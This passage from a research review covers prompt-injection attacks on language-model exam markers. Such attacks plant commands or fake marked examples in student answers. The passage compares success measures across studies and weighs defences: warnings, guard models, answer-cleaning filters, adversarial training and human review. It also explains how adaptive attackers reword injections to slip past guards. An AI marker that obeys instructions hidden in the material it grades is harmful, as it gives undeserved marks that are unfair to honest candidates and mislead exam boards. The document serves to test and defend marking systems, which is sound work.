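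The false examples also raise Michigan State's average because they were the most effective of its three attacks. Wharton tested no similar attack, and its researchers caution that more sophisticated attacks could have larger effects than those they measured.

The effect of length on vulnerability is unclear, because no study has inserted the same attack into short and long versions of the same work. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable with the longer papers, even though an added sentence makes up a smaller share of a research paper than of a short answer.

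The two headline measures can also give very different impressions of the same marks. Michigan State's measure is:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of answers with } m(x') > m(x)}{\text{number of answers}}$$

Here *m* is the mark, *x* is the original answer and *x′* is the answer with the attack added. Any rise counts, however small, and falls do not cancel rises. Suppose a model marks ten answers, each out of 10, and an attack raises six of them by one mark and lowers four by one mark. The success rate is 60%, but the average rise is 0.2 marks, or 2 percentage points.

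The Michigan State team also reported average gains, many of them large and statistically significant. The handwritten commands clearly worked on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate is most misleading where the average gain is small. On one set of questions, machine-written commands "succeeded" nearly 29% of the time against GPT-5 mini, but the average gain was only 3% of the scale and was not statistically significant.

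### Marking the same answer twice

Marks can rise without any attack, because a language model's marks may vary between runs. Hajizada and colleagues quote students in the earlier course who compared an AI marker to "spinning a slot machine". The researchers measured this variation by having four OpenAI models mark the same assignments from 23 students five times each. Temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness, explains much of the difference between the models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini can run at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness, but the GPT-5 models in the study could not go below 1.

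This variation produces false successes. If a model marks an unaltered answer twice under the same conditions, the second mark is as likely to be higher than the first as it is to be lower. The chance of a rise is therefore half the chance that the two marks differ:

$$P(m_2 > m_1) = \frac{1 - P(m_2 = m_1)}{2}$$

If a model marks the same answer 5 half the time and 6 the other half, two marks for that answer will differ half the time. An attack that did nothing would then appear to raise the mark 25% of the time.

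The same reasoning gives an upper limit for the four models. If all five of a student's totals are identical, re-marking does not raise the total. For the other students, at most half of the comparisons between two runs can show a rise.

| Model | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest gap between a student's totals | Most that a useless attack could "succeed" |
|---|---|---|---|
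| GPT-4.1 | 65.2% | 1 point | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.8% | 3 points | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 13.0% | 5 points | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.0% | 6.5 points | 44% |

These limits apply to the total mark for a 26-question assignment. The mark for one short answer would vary less. Even so, random variation could account for much of the 29% success rate that the Michigan State team found when it tested machine-written commands on the same model, GPT-5 mini.

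A fair test therefore needs a control, in which the model marks the unaltered answers a second time. If marks rise for 57% of attacked answers and 20% of unaltered ones, the attack accounts for only the difference of 37 percentage points. Each model needs its own control. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of under 10% against commands suggests that its marks vary less than GPT-5 mini's, so subtracting the same figure from every model's result would be wrong.

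The Michigan State researchers marked each answer five times and averaged the results, but they give no success rate for unaltered answers. Averaging makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the rises due to chance. If chance alone produces a rise 25% of the time, the average of five such rates is still about 25%. Wharton's design handles this better because it compares ten gradings of each altered paper with ten gradings of the original, and random rises and falls tend to cancel in the average.

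The Estonian result does not depend on such a control. Random variation would have lowered some marks, but all 100 essays gained at least two.

A control would have helped explain one of Hajizada and colleagues' own results. They tested six attacks on three questions, using a marker with several protections. None of the attacks raised GPT-4.1's marks. With GPT-4.1 mini, all six raised the mark on one question, by an average of 1 point out of 10, but had no such effect on the other two. All six may have worked on that question, but the researchers compared them with a single weak answer. If the model happened to mark that answer one point too low, every attack would have appeared to gain a point.

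### Where the instruction goes

A student controls only the answer, but some tests give the attacker more access. The role-play instruction in *GradingAttack* had a success rate of 49% on one set of questions when the researchers put it after the entire marking request. When they put it beside the student's answer, where a student could have written it, the rate was between 15% and 30%.

*GradingAttack* differs from a real exam in other ways. The seven models it tested were all open, had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and judged answers only as right or wrong. Four of the five question sets came without student answers, so 42 language models wrote the answers. Some of the attacks were also meant to make the marker reject correct answers, which a saboteur might want but a student would not. Those rejections were meant to keep the marker's overall accuracy from changing as much, so that the attack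 would be harder to notice.

*GradingAttack* counts every response that contains the verdict the attacker wanted as a success, so its success rate also includes some verdicts the attack may not have caused. In one comparison, the role-play instruction had a success rate of about 50%, but the share of wrong answers marked as right rose by only a little over 35 percentage points. The remaining successes were presumably verdicts the model would have given anyway.

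The best place to put an instruction in an answer depends on the model. Wanjura and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable to instructions at the end of a paper, while instructions there had little or no effect on Gemini 3 Pro. But *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* found that the end was the best place for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. A student who doesn't know which model will mark the work cannot be sure where to put the instruction.

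### Larger and newer models

Buying a stronger model may not solve the problem for an exam board. The Wharton results suggest that it would help, but Sahoo and colleagues found that attacks often succeeded against GPT-5 when it marked computer programs. They counted an attack as successful only if it raised the mark by more than 15% of the total, which excluded small random changes. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time for Python programs and 91% of the time for C++ programs. They suggest that C++'s wordier style hides the instructions better.

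The later GPT-5.2 barely reacted to commands in the Wharton papers. It may have been more resistant than GPT-5, but Sahoo and colleagues also used a wider range of attacks, and program code has more places to hide an attack. Resistance on essays is therefore weak evidence that a model can mark programming assignments safely.

The same model can respond very differently to attacks in two marking systems. GPT-4.1 gave the Estonian essays an average of 6.43 extra marks, but none of Hajizada and colleagues' six attacks raised the marks it gave notebook assignments. Only the second system had protections, but the subject, attacks and rubric also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the protections contributed.

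Few published injection tests cover newer models. *Beyond Unit Tests* appeared in November 2026 but tested injection only on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Habibullah and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, which coped with an unusually harsh instruction from the teacher. That result is encouraging, but it does not show whether the models would resist instructions hidden in students' answers.

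In July 2026, MPT Solutions' blog post *students are adversaries red teaming an llm grader* reported a small test of Claude Sonnet 5. The model resisted all 12 attacks, both with a protective prompt and with a plain request to mark the answer against the rubric. The post concludes that simple attacks no longer fool a model this strong, but with only 12 attempts, the result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 22%. The attacks were handwritten, two of each type, and the post calls them "first-generation". Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already resisted most simple commands, so the more informative test would be whether Sonnet 5 also resists the false examples.

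## Defences and what they cost

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored most injected commands but often accepted false examples, so an exam board can't rely on a good model alone. It can also train the model on attacks, add other software around it, or have people check its marks. Operators of face matchers have the same options. Most of these defences also cause errors on honest people's photographs or answers, so studies need to report those errors as well as the attacks the defences stopped.

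### Training on attacks

Adversarial training shows a system attacks while it is learning, together with the right answers. For a network that recognises faces, the problem is:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\eta_i| \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is an attack, which looks for the small change η that makes the network most wrong about a picture *x*. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error *J* on the altered picture. The attack has to run repeatedly during training, so the process takes longer than training on ordinary pictures alone, as Kilany and Mahfouz point out.

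Adversarial training often protects only against the kind of attack it used. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) tested standard adversarial training against the patterned eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues. Accuracy on unaltered faces dropped by about 20%, to below 70%, and accuracy under strong eyeglass attacks still fell below 40%. According to *FACESEC*, training on rectangular patches instead improved one network's robustness to the glasses by 80% but failed against patterned face masks. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that adversarially trained matchers did well against the fast gradient sign method, but their results varied widely against other attacks.

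Developers of automated markers can add fake answers to the training data and label them as incorrect. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues did this in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, using ACTA, an automated marker for medical questions. ACTA finds the human-marked answer most similar to each new answer and copies its mark if the two are similar enough. The researchers had about 36,700 real answers to 71 questions, and they added fakes that imitate a candidate who doesn't know the diagnosis. The table shows how many fakes ACTA accepted as correct.

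| Fake answer | No defence | Trained on all three kinds | Trained only on the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| A summary of the patient's case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| The right diagnosis listed with wrong ones | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Before the training, a candidate who listed several plausible diagnoses had a good chance of getting the mark. Afterwards the trick rarely worked, and ACTA's accuracy on real answers hardly changed.

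The last column is the best guide to how ACTA would handle an unfamiliar trick. Training on the other two kinds of fake helped a lot with summaries and lists but did nothing for copied words. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues conclude that the protection carries over between strategies, but it did so for only two of the three. The fakes were also simulated, and all concerned the same 71 questions. Because ACTA works by comparing answers, it might need new fakes for each new question.

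Training on attacks can have more serious drawbacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small language model that carries out tasks such as bank payments and travel bookings. Another model generated many of the training attacks. The average success rate of unfamiliar attacks fell from 33% to 20%, but for one family of attacks it rose from 26% to 31%. The generated attacks had concentrated on two formulas, so the model learned to resist those in particular. The share of ordinary tasks it completed also fell, from 62% to 50%.

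### Protective instructions

The easiest defence for a language model is to add a warning to the marking request. Li and colleagues at Michigan State University tested three warnings, separately and together. The first told the model to treat everything between two delimiters as the student's answer and ignore any instructions there. The second listed common tricks to disregard, and the third repeated at the end that only the original rubric counted.

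These warnings changed the marks for honest answers by less than 1%. They made handwritten commands and false examples less effective, but attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time on average against every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The position of the warning may matter. In a case study of Qwen3-4B, a warning placed before the student's answer reduced attention to the injected command (the weight the network gives it) by about 55%, while the two warnings placed after the answer reduced it by 28% and 32%. But the warnings also differed in wording, and attention is only an indirect sign of what determines the mark.

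### Checking the answer first

A guard model is a separate detector that screens each answer before it reaches the marker. The best one the Michigan State team tried, an off-the-shelf model called PIGuard, worked much better than the warnings. The table shows how often attacks still raised the mark under each defence.

| Marker | Commands, with warning | Commands, with PIGuard | False examples, with warning | False examples, with PIGuard |
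|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

The comparison favours PIGuard somewhat because, when it flagged an answer, the researchers gave that answer the mark it had received before the attack. A flagged answer therefore could not gain a mark by chance, whereas one marked under a warning could. An exam board would have to work out what a flagged answer deserved without the injected text.

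PIGuard caught 94% of the handwritten commands and 78% of the false examples. Its results also varied by subject. It caught about three quarters of the attacks of every kind in essays, and about half of the false examples in earth-science answers. Another guard, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the handwritten commands but only 3% of the false examples, so a test that used commands alone would have ranked it slightly above PIGuard.

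A detector that flags more answers is not necessarily better, because some of those answers may be honest. In one test on questions about artificial intelligence, a general language model used as the detector caught 96% of the handwritten commands, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 22% of the honest answers.

### Cleaning the answer

In *SteadyEval*, Anghel, Craciun and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the open model Mistral-7B to rewrite each answer with any injected instructions removed, then gave the result to the original model to mark. They tested this on 428 answers from university exams in machine learning and computer networking, marked from 1 to 10, and on four attacked versions of each answer.

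| Attack | Average gain, no filter | Average gain, with filter | Gained 2 points or more, no filter | Gained 2 points or more, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False marking policy | 2.15 | −0.39 | 54% | 27% |
| Hidden comment | 1.31 | 0.00 | 44% | 31% |
| Direct command | 1.15 | 0.18 | 42% | 36% |
| Role-play | 0.34 | 0.02 | 33% | 35% |

The filter reduced the average gain across all the attacks from 1.23 points to −0.05. This average overstates how well the filter works because it combines an average loss of 0.86 points in machine learning with an average gain of 0.82 in networking. Roughly a third of attacked answers still gained at least two points.

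The filter might do worse against real students than it did in the test. Anghel and colleagues trained and tested it on answers from the same two exams and on the same four types of attack. In three of the four types, they also put labels around the injected text that identified it as a student attack. The filter could have learned to look for these labels, which no student would include.

The filter also affected honest answers. In machine learning, it brought marks closer to human ones, reducing the average error from 2.81 points to 2.25. In networking, it raised the error from 2.59 to 3.27, and the marks were more than two points below the average of two human markers and the unfiltered system. Networking answers are often short and earn credit for exact protocol names or commands, so even a small deletion can lose marks. The researchers call their system a proof of concept that needs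 checking and calibration for each course.

Cleaning photographs before matching them can also reduce accuracy. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) tested JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, as a defence for the face matcher FaceNet. Accuracy on unaltered faces fell from 100% to 44%. Compression didn't help against the attacks either, and accuracy under one of them fell from 56% to 17%. The paper's own method did better by locating the suspicious patch and repairing only that area.

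Hajizada and colleagues also limit what they remove. Their marking system strips invisible characters, flags any answer that contained them for review, and disables any copies of the markers that separate the answer from the rest of the request. This should do little harm to honest students, but it doesn't remove commands written in plain words. The system also moves any mark outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one, but this doesn't help against an attacker who asks for 10 out of 10.

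### When most alarms are false

As with morph detectors, even a very accurate guard can flag more honest candidates than cheats if cheating is rare. On handwritten commands, PIGuard's recall, the share of attacks it caught, was 0.939. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that really contained an attack, was 0.996. But that test used equal numbers of attacked and honest answers. With recall *r* and precision *p*, the share of honest answers that it flagged was:

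$$f = \frac{r\,(1-p)}{p} = \frac{0.939 \times 0.004}{0.996} \approx 0.0038$$

That is a false alarm rate of about 0.4%. The table applies the same rates to an exam with 100,000 scripts.

| Scripts with an attack | Attacks caught | Honest scripts flagged | Share of flagged scripts with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 377 | 2% |
| 100 | 94 | 377 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 939 | 373 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 9,390 | 339 | 97% |

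With 100 attackers, four out of five flagged candidates would be innocent, so giving every flagged candidate zero would be very unfair. But the board could have people read all 471 flagged scripts, less than 0.5% of the total, at little cost. ETS handles flags from its BABEL filter this way.

The false alarm rate may also differ between subjects. On the artificial-intelligence questions, PIGuard's precision was 0.986 and it caught every handwritten command, which implies that it flagged about 1.4% of honest answers. At that rate, it would flag about 1,400 honest candidates in an exam with 100,000 scripts. A board should therefore measure the rate on its own past scripts before using a detector.

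### Combining several models

Several models can protect each other if they make different mistakes. Suppose that a trick fools each of three markers 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the trick fools at least two of them this often:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

That cuts the success rate from 10% to 2.8%. But if the same answers fool all three markers, it stays at 10%.

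Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues combined ACTA with four variants of BERT that other researchers had trained on medical or scientific text. When trained on all three kinds of fake, the best combination accepted 3.5% of the lists of diagnoses, compared with 4.1% for ACTA alone. When the lists were left out of the training, the figures were 6.8% and 6.7%, so combining the models didn't help. The models were similar in design and had trained on the same fakes, which probably gave them many of the same weaknesses.

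Combining more varied systems might work better. The researchers also had GPT-4 mark 100 answers of each kind without special training. It accepted only 1% of the lists but 11% of the answers made of copied words, while the trained ACTA accepted 4.1% and 1.7%. A board could require both systems to accept an answer, but it would lose any correct answer that either rejected. If each wrongly rejected 3% of correct answers, together they could reject up to 6%. Sending disagreements to a person would avoid this but require more human marking.

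Results for faces are more encouraging. In NIST's test, adding the scores of four good spoof detectors beat the best single detector on every type of impersonation attack. The detectors came from competing developers, so they may have shared fewer weaknesses.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these results come from fixed tests, in which the attacks don't change in response to the defence. An adaptive attack is one designed to beat a particular defence. If *m* is the mark for an altered answer *x′*, and a guard flags anything with a suspicion score *g* of *T* or more, the attacker's problem becomes:

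$$\max_{x'} \; m(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x') < T$$

The attacker can often keep the same request and reword it so that it no longer resembles the attacks the guard learned to recognise.

Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found that defences for image classifiers often failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence. According to *FACESEC*, such attacks had also broken many face recognition defences by 2021. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models. Most had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

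PIGuard did badly in a test of this kind by He et al., who used it to protect Qwen3-4B on tasks such as payments and bookings. PIGuard reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%. Against six adaptive attacks, the average was 33.8% with PIGuard and 32.1% without it. The adaptive test used only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, and none involved marking. But the comparison suggests that PIGuard gave no protection once attackers could adjust to it.

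Those attackers could make many attempts, in some cases up to 260 on a single task, and see the result of each, whereas an exam candidate gets only one attempt. However, if the board used an off-the-shelf guard, someone could practise on the same guard at home and sell an attack that worked. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that making one detector 10% better on a fixed test typically makes it no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. It recommends combining detectors that rely on different kinds of evidence.

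The defences that survived adaptive attacks may be hard to apply to marking. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When a separate program checked the model's replies for the secrets, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. That program could search for specific forbidden content, but a similar check on marks could not pick out an undeserved full mark, because it looks the same as a deserved one.

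He et al. trained a model to check that every action followed from the user's request, which kept the success rate of each of their six adaptive attacks below 10%. This check catches an unexpected bank transfer, but it may not catch a high mark that results from an attack, because the exam board asked the model to award marks.

### Human review

A person who reads the script may notice an attack they didn't already know about. Morley and Walland argue that examiners would notice very unusual words, especially if they recurred within a script or across several candidates' scripts. Experienced examiners might also see that answers had changed since previous years. This is plausible, and an examiner would almost certainly notice 32 invented examples of marked answers, but Morley and Walland did not measure it.

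Each examiner may see too few scripts to notice a rare trick. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 candidates use the same odd phrase, and each of 333 examiners marks about 300 randomly assigned scripts. Only about 12 examiners would see the phrase more than once. A program that searched all the scripts for repeated phrases would be much more likely to find the pattern, and examiners could then judge whether it had an innocent explanation.

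People can also miss attacks that look like good work. Morley and Walland acknowledge that examiners may not recognise a well-memorised answer. Human marks also correlate with length more strongly than language models' marks do, so a human check may be a weak defence against skilful padding. Border officers can similarly miss good morphs.

People who check a computer's decision tend to defer to it, a habit known as automation bias. It is unclear how strongly this affects examiners, but some ways a board can organise the review make it more likely. In the system that Hajizada and colleagues describe, staff review every score before release. They see the model's proposed mark, feedback and confidence, and can look at the least confident marks first. A successful attack might produce a confident mark with a convincing explanation, which could then be among the last they check. The model's feedback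 might not reveal the attack either, since feedback in the Wharton tests rarely mentioned the injected command.

Using e-rater only as a check, as ETS does, avoids this problem if the examiner marks the essay without seeing the software's score. But at least one person still has to read every essay, so the board saves only the cost of most second readings.

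## Designing an adversarial test for a marking system

An exam board that has chosen an automated marker and its defences still needs to know how often candidates could beat them. *Managing What We Can Measure* (Higgins and Heilman, 2014) sets out a method of altering real answers to test a marker before it goes live. *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), an ETS patent, describes software for this kind of test. A fuller test also has people mark the altered answers, because some alterations improve an essay.

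### An invented exam and its attackers

Suppose 60,000 candidates each have 45 minutes to type an essay. A guard model screens the essays and sends suspicious ones to an examiner. A language model marks the rest from 1 to 6 using a rubric, and a 4 is a pass.

The board starts with the threat model. The most dangerous opponent is probably a coaching company that wants its pupils to pass. The company knows the rubric, the past questions and the fact that a language model does the marking. It can practise on public models but not on the board's own system, and it learns how its pupils did only when the results come out. The pupils can type whatever they like, but they can't paste text, so they have to memorise any trick. That rules out the Michigan State study's long set of false examples, but pupils could memorise one or two short ones.

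The board might also test a worst case in which an employee leaks the full marking request. It should report those results separately, because the attacker in that case is much better informed.

### Preparing the scripts

The testers choose five families of attack, each aimed at a different weakness:

- Repetition copies paragraphs from the candidate's own essay.
- A memorised opening replaces the first paragraph with a general one that the candidate has learned beforehand.
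- A searched phrase is a few words that a search on another model has picked out.
- A command tells the marker what to do.
- A false example imitates a marked answer.

The testers also prepare a neutral addition, a harmless remark about as long as the shorter attacks. If it raises marks as much as a phrase from the search does, the search has found nothing more effective than a harmless remark.

Testers develop the attacks on practice scripts, then stop changing them and apply them to 300 new scripts. Otherwise they might choose wordings that happen to work only on the practice scripts. Researchers had the same problem with master faces, which they first tested on the same people they had used to find them.

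The 300 scripts come from past sessions and cover several questions, with 60 scripts at each mark from 1 to 5. Scripts that got a 6 are left out because their marks can't rise. If 3% of candidates get a 1, a simple random sample of 300 would contain only about nine of their scripts, too few to show how much the weakest candidates could gain.

### Marking every copy

Each script has seven versions: the original, the neutral addition and the five attacks. Two examiners read each version, which makes 4,200 readings. With 14 examiners, each can read one version of every script, so no one sees the same essay twice. At five minutes a reading, each examiner needs 25 hours. The board assigns the versions at random, so that strict examiners are as likely as lenient ones to get any given version.

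The examiners shouldn't know which copies the testers have altered. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2022) describes how ETS checks whether its human markers have become stricter or more lenient over time. In one case study, ETS mixes 2,000 old scripts, including at least 25 at every mark, with new ones, and the markers can't tell which are old.

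Some attacks are impossible to hide from a reader. An examiner who sees a command to the marking software may want to punish the candidate with a 1. If the essay deserves a 3, the software would then look two marks too generous, even if the attack had not changed its mark. The board should ask examiners to mark the rest of the answer normally and record any suspicion separately. Those records also show how often a human check would catch each attack.

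The examiners must mark the originals again. Some of the scripts that got a 2 deserved a 3 but had a strict examiner, so when other examiners re-mark a group of 2s, the average will usually rise a little, perhaps to 2.3. Comparing the altered copies with the old marks would wrongly attribute that 0.3 rise to the attack.

The software marks each of the 2,100 texts ten times, using the model version, settings and marking request planned for the real exam. A low temperature may not make the marks stable. Williamson cites work by Tate and colleagues in which lowering the temperature made some models' marks more variable. She also reports that a generative marker may return a punctuation mark instead of a number. The testers should count such failures separately, because scoring them as zero would make an attack look less effective than it was.

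### Subtracting the human change

For each script, the main measure is the change in the machine's mark minus the change in the human mark for the same alteration:

$$I = \big[m(x') - m(x)\big] - \big[h(x') - h(x)\big]$$

Here *m* is the machine's average mark over ten runs, *h* is the average of the two examiners' marks, *x* is the original and *x′* is the altered copy. Higgins and Heilman's simplest measure, *G*, used only the first bracket. That is enough when the alteration is irrelevant words, but not when it might improve the essay.

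Suppose that the test gives these average results for the 60 scripts at mark 3:

| Alteration | Machine change | Human change | Human-adjusted inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral addition | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Repetition | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| Memorised opening | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Searched phrase | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Command | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| False example | +1.2 | −0.2 | +1.4 |

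Repetition is a more serious problem than the memorised opening, even though the opening raised the software's marks more. Examiners also gave higher marks to essays with the memorised opening, by nearly as much as the software did. But they marked the repetitive essays down, so the software's error on those essays was larger than the 0.5 it added.

The figure for the memorised opening may be low because examiners also took it for the candidate's own work. The measure compares how easily software and people are fooled, so it misses any trick that fools both. Boards have to deal with memorised material in other ways, such as ETS's more specific questions.

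The measure can also be high when the software's mark has not changed. If a tester deletes an essay's main argument, and examiners lower their mark by one while the software leaves its mark unchanged, the inflation is +1. No candidate would gain by deleting part of a good essay, though someone might gain by never writing the argument. The board should publish both changes in marks beside the final figure so that readers can tell these cases apart.

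Sixty scripts give only a rough average. If the inflation for individual scripts has a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% margin of error is about 0.23:

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 0.23$$

The results for repetition and false examples are well outside that margin. The result for the searched phrase is barely outside it, and the phrase's advantage over the neutral addition is only 0.2, so it may have worked just by making the essay longer.

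The results for the other mark levels might look like this:

| Human-adjusted inflation | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 | Mark 4 | Mark 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Memorised opening | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Searched phrase | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Command | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| False example | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

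The memorised opening raised scores by an average of less than 0.2 across the five levels, which hides a gain of 0.6 for the weakest scripts. The software evidently gave higher marks for a fluent first paragraph even when the rest of the essay was poor.

An average across levels also needs weights, because the sample deliberately has equal numbers at each mark. The simple average for repetition is 0.60, but the weighted average is 0.71 if 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of these candidates are at marks 1 to 5.

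The board will also want to know how many people who should fail would pass. Suppose that in a single run, 9 of the 60 unaltered scripts at mark 3 get at least a 4, and 41 do so with a false example added. The attack has raised the pass rate by 53 percentage points, from 15% to 68%.

Some attacks, such as a nonsense essay, have no original to compare with. For these, testers can subtract the human mark from the machine's mark, then subtract the average difference between the two on honest essays. If the software gives a nonsense essay 4 and examiners give it 1, and the software normally marks honest essays 0.2 higher than examiners do, the inflation is 2.8 marks.

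### When no attack succeeds

Suppose that a better marker resists all 300 commands, with success defined beforehand as a rise of at least one mark in the average of the ten runs. The true success rate, *p*, could still be above zero. To find a 95% upper bound, the tester looks for the rate at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

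The bound is about 1%. If 5,000 candidates tried commands like these, up to about 50 successes would be consistent with the test result. For a single mark level, with only 60 attempts, the bound is about 5%.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Putting one command into 300 essays tests that command thoroughly but reveals little about others. If the testers wrote 30 commands and used each in ten essays, and success depended almost entirely on the wording, they would effectively have 30 attempts and a bound of about 9.5%. Running the same text ten times adds no independent attempts either. The testers should write a different command for each script if they can, and vary the approach as well as the vocabulary.

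Even then, the 1% applies only to attacks like those in the sample. It doesn't cover false examples, or commands from someone who has studied the guard model. The board therefore needs a separate adaptive round, in which a skilled team that knows the defences tries to beat them within a fixed time and number of queries. If the team fails, that is useful evidence, but it can't be converted into a percentage for all future attackers.

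### Lessons that carry over from faces

Most lessons from face testing apply to marking, though some are harder to follow. The simplest lesson is to report each type of attack separately. At mark 3, the five attacks in the invented exam gain an average of 0.58, but a coaching company would teach the false example, which gains 1.4.

Face tests report errors on honest users as well as missed attacks, and a marking test should do the same by including several thousand ordinary scripts. The *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment*, which the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers produced in 2022, count especially creative answers and answers affected by a disability or assistive technology as unusual responses, alongside "bad-faith responses" written to trick the software. A filter for strange text might flag all of these. The board should therefore publish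 false alarm rates for groups such as disabled candidates and those writing in a second language, as face testers do for age and ethnicity.

A board can keep its test items secret more easily than NIST could in one respect, because each exam session gives it new scripts to alter. But if the marking system runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier receives every test item, so the contract needs to forbid the supplier from keeping the items or training on them.

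Morph detectors did much worse on morphs made with unfamiliar software, so the board should also withhold at least one family of attacks from whoever builds its defences and report the results for that family separately.

Face paint that worked well in edited photographs was far weaker on real faces. Altered scripts are also simulations, because a program inserts the trick perfectly and without using any exam time. A real candidate may misremember a phrase or spend ten minutes typing it instead of finishing the essay. A second stage could recruit students, teach half of them the most successful attack, and give everyone the usual 45 minutes. If the taught group's machine marks rise no more than its human marks, the attack isn't practical.

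Face testers learned to measure the matcher and spoof detector together, and a board should likewise test its guard, marker and human checks as one system. Suppose the guard misses 20% of false examples and the marker, tested alone, is fooled by 60% of them. Multiplying the two suggests that 12% would get past both. The real figure could be much higher if the wordings that escape the guard also work best on the marker, and only a test of the whole system would show this.

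Repeat tests matter even more for language models than for face matchers because, as Williamson notes, suppliers sometimes change their models without warning. A board could run a small fixed set of original and altered scripts before each session and repeat the full test whenever the model, marking request or guard changes.

Naming products in published test results probably helped to improve commercial face software. According to research that Williamson reviews, evidence for an automated marker applies only to a particular exam and population. A useful public result for a marking system would therefore identify the model version, subject, type of question and candidates, as well as the product.

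### Where marking is different

A face tester knows the right answer before the test starts, but someone testing a marking system has to pay examiners to establish the right mark, and they will disagree. In another of ETS's case studies, the kappa between two human markers ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 across five short-answer questions. An attack that raises marks slightly would be much harder to detect on a question with a kappa of 0.53 than on one with a kappa of 0.85.

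Averaging reduces this problem because much of the disagreement between examiners is random. McCaffrey and colleagues distinguish this disagreement from the difference between examiners' marks and the software's, which may also include a systematic error that the software repeats on every script. Adding scripts makes such an error easier to detect, but it doesn't help if the examiners share a bias, such as a liking for long essays.

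A candidate usually gets one attempt and no feedback, so the repeated queries that work on face matchers won't work here. The main result should therefore come from attacks prepared on other models. If the board reports only attacks that its testers refined on the live marker, it will overstate what an ordinary candidate could do.

However, a success rate that seems tolerable for one attacker may be unacceptable if everyone can quickly copy the method. Morley and Walland imagine a few students who discover words that raise their marks and share them anonymously online, so that thousands of others inflate theirs. Each impostor at a passport gate, by contrast, has to turn up in person with a suitable document. In the invented exam, if 2,000 candidates at mark 3 used the false example, roughly 1,070 more of them would pass.

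Williamson points out that exam papers in England rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand, so a board can't test attacks on real answers to the coming paper. It can instead test them on several past questions and see how much the results vary. If the inflation from repetition is between 0.8 and 1.0 on six different questions, a similar figure is likely on the seventh. If it ranges from 0 to 2, the result for a new question is hard to predict.

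After the exam, the board could also alter a small sample of the new scripts and run them through the marker before issuing results. Schneider and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, go further and recommend checking an automated short-answer marker against human marks for every new exam. They admit that this removes much of the saving from automated marking. Each test of the marker is more useful for English-language tests, which reuse similar tasks, than for a school exam with new questions every summer.

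### What exam bodies and the law ask for

In *The future of standardised assessment*, Aloisi (2023) argues that AI's unreliability, bias and lack of explainability each make exam results less valid, which would reduce trust in national exams. He uses a model in which trust depends on ability, benevolence, integrity and predictability, and evidence that an exam is valid supports all four. Fixing these problems might make AI-assisted exams as sound as traditional ones, but he doubts that it would fully reassure the public unless quality assurance also changed.

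An adversarial test mainly provides evidence about ability and predictability. The board's integrity depends more on how it handles a bad result. A board that ran an excellent test but hid the failures would deserve less trust than one that never claimed its marker was secure.

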